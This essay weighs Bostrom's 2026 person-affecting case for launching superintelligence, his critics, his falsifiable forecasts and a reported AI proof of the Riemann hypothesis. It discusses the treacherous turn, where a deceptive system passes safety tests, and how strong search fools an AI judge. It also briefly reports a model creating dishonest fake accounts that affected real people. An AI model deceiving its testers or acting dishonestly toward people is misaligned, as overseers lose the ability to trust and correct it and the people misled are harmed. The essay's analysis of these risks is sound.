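In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a bypass. The patient could die on the operating table, but without surgery will probably die within months. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette that critics of AI development often make, because a person who refuses to play goes home safely. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases and reverse aging.

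In the paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. An impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might live later. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a computer simulation.

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, the average person now alive has about 40 years left. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's annual chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which is about 0.07 percent. A person with that chance every year would live for about 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years when

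(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. At a 90 percent risk of extinction, the average is still 0.10 × 1,400 = 140 years, more than three times the 40 years people can expect without superintelligence.

The reader has to supply x, because the calculation doesn't estimate it. The 97 percent is the highest risk that would be worth taking, not an estimate of the actual risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent would both conclude that launching now is better than never launching. Bostrom could have done this arithmetic in 2014 without changing what he wrote about catastrophe as a plausible default outcome. Levy understates the argument when he introduces the paper as saying that a "small chance" of annihilation might be worth the risk.

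The limit is sensitive to what people would gain and how they value it. Bostrom considers several changes of this kind, and the simple model shows how much each one matters:

| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years after success, all years equally valuable | 97% |
| Each extra year adds a little less value | about 93% |
| Only 60 years after success | 33% |
| Future years count for 3% less with each year of delay | about 44% |
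| The same discount, but life after success is twice as good | about 72% |

Bostrom bases the 93 percent on a risk-aversion figure from health economics, which makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. A person with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

Discounting has a much larger effect. At 3 percent a year, an expected 40 years count as about 18, and an expected 1,400 count as about 33, because the later centuries are worth almost nothing today. Much of the case for taking an enormous risk therefore comes from valuing the year 3000 as highly as next year. A large enough improvement in the quality of life would restore that case. If life after success were ten times as good, the limit on acceptable risk would be about 94 percent even with discounting.

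### How long to wait

People could launch AI later rather than now or never, so Bostrom next asks how long they should wait while researchers make it safer. Waiting lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but some people die in the meantime.

In Bostrom's model, an average of 40 years left to live means that 1 person in 40, or 2.5 percent, dies each year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent and another year of research would cut it by a tenth, to 45 percent. If people launch now, a person has a 50 percent chance of living to see success. If they wait a year, the chance is 0.975 × 0.55, or about 54 percent.

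| Risk now | Risk in a year | Chance of seeing success: launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 53.6% |
| 10% | 9% | 90% | 88.7% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 50% | 49.2% |

Waiting to launch superintelligence helps when the risk that it kills everyone is high and research is lowering that risk at a good pace. It doesn't help when the risk is already fairly low, or when research achieves so little that people die during the wait for almost no gain in safety. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the risk soon becomes acceptable. The longest waits come when progress is neither very slow nor very fast, and in most of the paper's cases they last less than ten years. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still near 20 percent.

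That result depends on the 2.5 percent death rate. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or less than 0.8 percent. The model's rate is higher because it is constant, while real people's risk of death is low when they are young and much higher when they are old. At the actual rate, waiting a year would be worthwhile even at a 10 percent risk, since 0.992 × 0.91 is slightly more than 0.90. The gap between the model's rate and the actual rate shrinks as people now alive grow older, so the constant rate most distorts the results for short waits, which the paper mainly recommends.

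Bostrom also points out that the best launch date differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch, and many of them won't live to see a safer one. If a society gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, as prioritarians recommend, the best date is earlier. It would be later if a life were complete at about 70, because the young would then have the most to lose and the old would have little to gain. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because many people over 80 strongly want to keep living.

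### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The paper's main practical idea is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly, which Bostrom doesn't distinguish sharply from superintelligence, and then pause briefly before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and hardly any after that.

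If that is right, a short pause is well worth taking. Suppose three months of work on the finished system would halve the risk from 20 to 10 percent. At the model's death rate, about 0.6 percent of people would die during those months, so the chance of living to see success would rise from 80 percent to 0.994 × 0.90, or about 89 percent. A further year that cut the risk only from 10 to 9 percent would not be worth it. In many of the cases Bostrom examines, the best choice is to reach AGI sooner than the world otherwise would, because the valuable research can then start earlier.

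A pause also requires someone able to carry it out. A company three months ahead of its rivals can't stop for a year and stay ahead. Bostrom says that his calculations don't by themselves imply any particular policy, and he lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to secret or military projects, hardware might keep improving so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends, or a pause meant to be short might become permanent.

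In the last of his models, the decision-makers don't know how dangerous the finished system is. They begin with seven possible levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, and treat them as equally likely, so the average is 50 percent. These starting odds are another input chosen for the model. They then test the system, which fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. By Bayes's theorem, a single pass would lower the average to about 20 percent, and a single failure would raise it to about 80.

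This assumption is remarkable given the treacherous turn. In the 2014 book, the dangerous machine passes its tests, and Bostrom declared behavioral testing defeated, whereas in the 2026 model, a system with a 99 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails 99 tests in 100. The two can be reconciled if the tests examine the system's internals, or if the system isn't clever enough to deceive anyone. Bostrom also describes the tests as crude, since they can seldom distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. But if a deceptive system could pass them, anyone who launched sooner because of repeated passes would be making the mistake he had warned about.

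### What the critics objected to

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, called the paper's position abhorrent, although he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his own views on AI. His main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, and Häggström thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He imagines asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects that most would find the question crazy rather than answer 95 percent or even 1 percent.

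The surgery comparison is weak at this point. It can show that an operation is in a patient's interests, but the patient may still refuse it, even if it would lengthen their life on average. People also care about more than how long they live and how good they feel, and many want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another. He argues that it largely cancels out, since the old may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents'. But he applies this only to people who are already alive, and there is no opposing wish to cancel the wish for the human race to survive.

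Other critics responded on a forum where Bostrom had posted the paper, and one compared its standpoint to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone in the way of a personal goal. The paper's figures illustrate the objection. A program that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years would give an average of 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years. That is more than 40, so the program would be acceptable under a rule based only on average years.

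A defender can answer that the 97 percent would be sacrificed for the others, while in Bostrom's gamble everyone shares the same risk and the same prize. That difference is real, but choosing the survivors by lottery would remove it. Each person would then have the same 3 percent chance of a very long life as in the gamble, and nearly everyone would still find the lottery monstrous, even though it would leave 240 million people to carry on and the gamble would probably leave nobody. The defender can still say that the lottery involves killing people on purpose and the launch does not. The objection is much weaker at a risk of 2 or 3 percent, since people accept risks of that size in actual surgery.

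Another criticism is that the simple model has only two outcomes, death and success. A superintelligence controlled by a few people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude. If each year of misery cancels a year of good life, launching is worthwhile only when the chance of success exceeds the chance of equally long misery by about 3 percentage points. This condition is easy to meet if success is likely, but if success has a 10 percent chance, an 8 percent chance of misery makes launching not worthwhile. Several readers also thought that progress against aging might come without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that this would be a reason to wait longer. In an example from the paper, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years and lose about as many lives as they would by waiting less than 10 years now.

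Bostrom replied that he wouldn't call the person-affecting view correct or endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one element of a more complicated ethical view and thinks it is useful to work out its consequences separately. He answered the complaint that governments don't decide things this way by saying that they come closer to serving present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. His earlier papers, which took the impersonal perspective, were therefore even further from ordinary politics. His critic pointed out that someone can care less about future people than about present ones without being indifferent to extinction.

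Häggström had expected a reply of this kind. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The charge is only partly fair. The paper's subtitle includes the words "Existing People", and Bostrom explains the restriction before he gives any results. But in the abstract he says without qualification that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, and people will repeat that line more often than the explanation. Bostrom had the same problem with the chapter title "Is the default outcome doom?"

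### Three explanations of the change

Bostrom's greater optimism doesn't seem to come from a belief that catastrophe is now less likely. He told Raskin that events had vindicated his concerns, and according to second-hand reports, his estimate of the risk has gone up. Häggström, who would have every reason to point out a retreat, says Bostrom still considers extinction plausible and substantially likely. The 2026 paper contains no estimate. There is some indirect evidence that he does think catastrophe is less likely, since he reportedly finds a slower takeoff more credible than before, and a slower takeoff would give people more time to correct mistakes.

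A change in values would explain the paper more directly, because its conclusion depends heavily on whose lives count. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom wrote that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. By that standard, a year's delay that led to 62 million deaths could be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point. In the example above, where the risk was near 20 percent, a year's delay had to lower it by about 2 percentage points. Both calculations can use the same estimate of the danger.

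However, Bostrom had described both perspectives long before 2026. *Superintelligence* has a section headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed", and the book's last sentence calls reducing existential risk our principal moral priority "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". The 2026 paper works out the person-affecting perspective in detail, though Bostrom denies that it is his own overall view. The change is in which perspective he chose to develop. Häggström insists that Bostrom is responsible for that choice, especially as he left the impersonal analysis for later and there may be no later opportunity.

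The third explanation, that he moved on to a different neglected topic, fits the evidence best. In 2014 he was writing against people who ignored superintelligence. According to the forum paraphrase of the Boeree interview, he said that he had always written about both good and bad futures, but that warning people about the pitfalls had once seemed more urgent. By 2026 many people were giving such warnings. He told Levy that some of their arguments had "irked" him, and gave *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an example. In the 2026 paper he writes that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

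This explanation does involve a changed forecast, but one about what people will do. Arguing against a permanent halt to AI makes sense only if people might impose one. One forum reader was very surprised that Bostrom took a permanent, worldwide ban seriously. In the paper, he lists a pause that becomes a permanent ban among the things that could go wrong, and again he doesn't say how likely it is.

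## What evidence could refute each reading

Bostrom has seldom attached a date or a number to a claim, so there have been few chances to prove him wrong. One exception is in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, in a table of games that computers could play.

### The Go forecast

Bostrom reported that the Zen series of Go programs had reached 6 dan, the level of a very strong amateur, in fast games by 2012. Go programs had been improving by about one dan, or grade, a year. He wrote that if this continued, they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016, less than two years after the book came out. It beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, the next year.

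Read strictly, the forecast wasn't wrong, because it said only "might" and depended on the rate of improvement staying the same, and the rate jumped. But anyone who used it as a best guess would have expected the match between 2022 and 2024, six to eight years too late.

Bostrom's Go forecast is still a good example of a refutable claim, because it names a milestone, a measured rate and a rough date. If programs had kept gaining a dan a year until 2024 and the champion still beat them easily, readers would have known that something was wrong with the reasoning, even though Bostrom wrote only that programs "might" win by then. The actual error doesn't support the view that he exaggerated the pace of AI, since he expected this milestone too late.

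A few other claims in the chapter can be tested as time passes. Bostrom reports surveys in which the median expert gave a 90 percent chance that by 2075 a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. He wrote that a 10 percent chance of no such machine by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low. Suppose he would have said 20 percent. If such a machine exists by 2075, his squared-error score will be 0.20² = 0.04, which is worse than the experts' 0.10² = 0.01 but not bad. The experts also gave a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI, and a 75 percent chance that it would arrive within thirty. Bostrom thought it would probably arrive sooner than they expected, but he didn't say how much higher his own figures were.

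The four ideas at the core of the argument have no dates. Bostrom remarks that since the 1940s, forecasters have often placed human-level AI about twenty years away, which may be roughly the time left in a forecaster's career and so limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong. A forecast without a date carries even less risk for its author, because there is no deadline by which it must come true.

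### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which matters to mathematicians because the answer helps them estimate how often prime numbers occur. On page 123 of his book, Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to settle the hypothesis. It turns the Solar System into computers, including the bodies of the people who wanted to know the answer. The scenario is older than the book, and LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

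On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. In the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge writes that he steered the work toward combining two quite different ideas, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who work on the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the result.

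Claude didn't turn anything into computers, but this isn't evidence against Bostrom, because the case met none of the conditions in his example. As far as anyone knows, settling the hypothesis was a task that Claude was working on with Alpöge, not its final goal. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes Bostrom's AI as one that someone asks to prove the hypothesis. This makes the two cases look more alike than they are, since doing what someone asks doesn't usually mean having it as a final goal. Claude also isn't a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since it doesn't greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, and it had no decisive strategic advantage.

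With those conditions unmet, the harmless outcome is almost no evidence against his forecast. Suppose one person fears Bostrom's scenario and another dismisses it. Before the proof, the fearful one gave a 99.9 percent chance that the Claude of 2026 would finish without disaster, and the other gave 99.99 percent. A third person, who thought the two views equally likely to be right, should now give the fearful one a probability of

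0.999 / (0.999 + 0.9999) = 0.4998,

or 49.98 percent instead of 50. The possibility claim is safer still, because one harmless proof can't show that a harmful one is impossible.

### What the proof does tell us

The proof does refute the claim that any AI able to settle the Riemann hypothesis would be immediately dangerous. A few people had said something close to this. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Such uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce some that is. He expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything that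 people can reliably test, including improvements to AI itself. He is forecasting future danger, so an uneventful week in November doesn't refute his claim. But he put the danger in the "unpredictably immediate future", which makes it hard to say when any evidence would refute it.

The proof is strong evidence about the pace of progress. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled in 2035, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, had given a 10 percent chance that another of the Millennium Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. Claude itself had put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent. As with Go, these forecasters expected slower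 progress. The proof makes it harder to argue that superintelligence must be far away, but Bostrom's argument never required it to be near.

It is less clear what the proof shows about other abilities. Bostrom recalls that a special-purpose program came to play chess like a grandmaster, though people had once thought this would take a high degree of general intelligence. Williams suggests that AI might likewise solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. Häggström thinks AI research is much closer to mathematics than wedding planning is, and fears that AI could begin improving itself within months. He also reports how Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, responded to the suggestion that the Riemann hypothesis may simply have been easier than people thought. Soares granted the point, but answered that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier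 to find than people think. His argument is the stronger one, but it concerns the speed of the takeoff and has no bearing on what a machine would want.

The proof is evidence about Claude's goals mainly because of how Claude behaved while working on the problem. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to try to settle the hypothesis. Claude got only a partial result, offered to write a paper about it, and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. This failed attempt is a little more informative than the successful one, because an agent that badly wants something out of its reach has the most reason to look for more resources, and Claude didn't seize any.

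Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues more broadly that AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely in the world on its own, and that it stayed trustworthy enough for people to leave it working unsupervised for weeks. People may therefore be able to use such systems to solve the remaining safety problems. But the possibility of a treacherous turn weakens a record of harmless work as evidence, and there were also contrary cases in 2026, such as the Claude Mythos 5 exercise that affected real people. A commenter on Snider's post added that his hope assumes a solution exists. If lasting control of a superintelligence is impossible, or far harder than the Riemann hypothesis, then the proof means that the danger is closer but a solution is not.

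### Machines that know what people mean

What language models understand is also evidence. Bostrom's best-known examples are of perverse instantiation, such as the machine that makes people smile by paralyzing their faces. According to IEET's recap, if its programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, the machine could instead stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If you ask a current language model how to make people smile, it will suggest jokes, kindness or photographs of dogs.

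In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should count against some older arguments for the danger, especially those from MIRI, because it could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. He took MIRI to have treated giving a machine a usable way of doing this as very hard. He didn't accuse anyone of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand what people wanted. Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty had always been getting a machine to want what humans value, not getting it to know what they value. Other defenders could cite *The Value Learning Problem*, a MIRI paper from before the era of chatbots, which warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

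Bostrom had also made this point in chapter 8, where he imagines a reader protesting that a superintelligence would realize that people who asked for happiness didn't want an endless drugged loop. He answers, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant. *Superintelligence 12*, a session of Grace's reading group, summarized the point the same way. Evidence that a machine understands what people mean therefore can't refute his example, which already includes such a machine. A critic who says that Bostrom expected superintelligent machines to misunderstand us has misread him.

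A more careful criticism is about timing. Bostrom's machine understands everything by the end of its development, but its programmers have to give it a goal near the beginning, when it may understand very little. By the time it can grasp what they meant, it no longer has any reason to change its goal. Language models seem to have reversed that order. They acquired a good grasp of human intentions while they were still too weak to take over anything, so developers can train them on examples and feedback that rely on that grasp instead of defining happiness in code.

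When one reader made this criticism in an online discussion, others correctly objected that Bostrom doesn't say in the passage what an immature machine would understand. The criticism is stronger against his claim that a goal such as calculating pi is "technically a lot easier" to build in than a humane one. If a machine already has the concept of human welfare, the gap in difficulty between the two goals ought to be smaller than it looked in 2014, though this doesn't affect the orthogonality thesis.

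How much this understanding narrows the gap depends on how people use it. Suppose a language model judges plans for another machine, and mistakes one terrible plan in 10,000 for an excellent one. If a person submits ten terrible plans, the chance that any gets through is about 0.1 percent. If a superintelligence searches a million terrible plans for the ones the judge rates highest, about 100 will get through, and the search will find them. A judge that is good enough for everyday use could still fail against a strong search.

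A model can also know that an action is wrong and still take it. Claude Mythos 5 very probably could have explained why its fake accounts were dishonest. To learn whether models care about doing the right thing, researchers have to look at what they do when it requires giving something up and they don't suspect a test. High marks on ethics questions are evidence of knowledge. They are also some evidence of goals, since training may instill both together, but they aren't conclusive.

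In his first chapter, Bostrom made one claim about language that evidence could refute. He wrote that anyone who built an AI able to understand language as well as a human adult would "in all likelihood" have built one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be "a very short step" away. AI arguably now understands language that well, and the result so far is mixed. The same kind of model that understands ordinary English also proves theorems and writes software, which few people would have predicted from its skill with words. But years after models could first hold a fluent conversation, they are still unreliable at some open-ended work that many people do every day. Defenders can say that the models don't yet fully understand language, or that a short step can take several years, but these replies make the claim less informative with each year that passes.

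### The motte and the bailey

The replies to Barnett annoyed some readers, who felt that the defenders had changed their claim after the fact. Häggström made the same charge, known as motte-and-bailey, against Bostrom's 2026 paper. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the maneuver in 2005 by comparing it to a medieval castle. The bailey is the pleasant open land where people want to live but which they can't easily defend. When somebody attacks, they retreat to the motte, a mound with a cramped tower, and they return to the bailey once the attackers leave.

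A motte-and-bailey charge against the superintelligence argument would be that its proponents, when challenged, retreat from "catastrophe is likely" (the bailey) to "catastrophe is possible" (the motte). Critics have made this charge specifically about the different versions of the orthogonality thesis.

A writer who retreats to a weaker claim when criticized can look the same as an honest writer who was misread and points to the weaker claim they made all along. Suppose a company advertises a syrup as a cure for colds. When a doctor complains, the company says it only meant that the syrup might help some people, but it keeps the same price and advertisement. Another company printed "may ease symptoms" on the label from the start and priced its syrup like a cough sweet, but a newspaper reported it as a cure. Both companies end up saying that their syrup might help. We can tell them apart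 by checking whether the modest claim was on record before anyone objected, and whether what the company asks of its customers fits that claim.

In writing about AI, the test is whether the weaker claim was on record beforehand and whether the practical conclusions became weaker too. Both are matters of degree. A qualification in a title counts for more than one in an endnote, and people can honestly change their minds if they say so.

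### Bostrom and the people who cite him

The textual record favors Bostrom. The footnote about logical possibility dates from 2012, and the qualifiers were in the book before any reviewer complained about it. In chapter 1, he writes that people should study the risks of an intelligence explosion with the utmost seriousness even if the explosion had "but a moderately small probability" of happening, and he adds that nobody knows the probability to be that small. So he had said before the reviews that his case for research didn't depend on a high estimate.

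His practical conclusions mostly fit the weaker claim too. More research on controlling superintelligence is a modest thing to ask for if the danger is merely plausible. His closing chapter goes further, with reducing existential risk as "our principal moral priority" from an impersonal standpoint. *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a blogger's selection, includes the calculation that helps to explain why. If there are no other civilizations in the observable universe, Bostrom reckons, the future could contain at least 10^58 human lives, lived as computer simulations. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion would then be worth

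10^−12 × 10^58 = 10^46

lives on average. Someone who accepts this sum needn't weaken the conclusion when the estimated risk falls, because almost any risk would support it. That clears Bostrom of smuggling in a forecast, but it also means that the second half of the test can hardly catch anyone who reasons this way. Evidence about AI would barely matter to them unless it showed that nothing they did could change the risk.

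The weakest part of Bostrom's defense is the book's most quoted image. Before an intelligence explosion, he writes, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". He calls the chance that everyone will put it down "almost negligible", and adds that "some little idiot is bound to press the ignite button". That last remark is an unconditional forecast that somebody will set off an intelligence explosion, stated with more confidence than his "somewhat likely" in the preface. The bomb image also implies that the explosion will be destructive. It is understandable that readers of that page believe Bostrom predicted disaster, even though he says in the same passage that the explosion might be many decades off.

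Some writers who cite Bostrom state the bolder claim. David Denkenberger and colleagues, in a paper comparing the value of work on food security with work on AI, cite him for the statement that a superintelligence's goals are "essentially arbitrary". Bostrom did say that the goals might be anything, but the phrase could also mean that they are effectively random, which he did not say. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, describes the scenario most closely associated with Bostrom's book and says that the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's, where Bostrom wrote "could easily". These are overstatements or loose summaries, but neither is a motte-and-bailey unless the author retreats to the weaker claim when challenged and then returns to the stronger one.

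Yudkowsky passes the test in a different way. He publicly distinguished what a machine knows from what it wants long before Barnett wrote, and he hasn't retreated to a possibility claim. He forecasts that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and he recommends stopping development. The forecast may be wrong, and people should ask him what evidence would make him less confident in it, but he hasn't changed it in response to the criticism.

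The charge fits better when someone lowers their probability estimate but keeps the same demand. Suppose a campaigner says that superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, and calls for a worldwide ban. A critic points out that orthogonality shows only what is possible. The campaigner replies that nobody can be sure, that even a 5 percent chance would be terrible, and that the ban is as necessary as ever. A 5 percent chance of extinction might well justify a ban, but the campaigner would need a new argument that weighs the ban's drawbacks against a risk 18 times smaller. The retreat was honest if the campaigner makes that argument and uses 5 percent from then on, but not if they return to 90 percent in the next speech.

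Critics of Bostrom can fail the same test. A critic might say that the Riemann proof refutes his argument and, when reminded of the conditions in his example, answer that the proof is at least some evidence that AI is safe. By the earlier calculation, that evidence raises the probability that AI is safe by about 0.02 percentage points. A critic who falls back on this weaker claim should no longer say that the example has been refuted.
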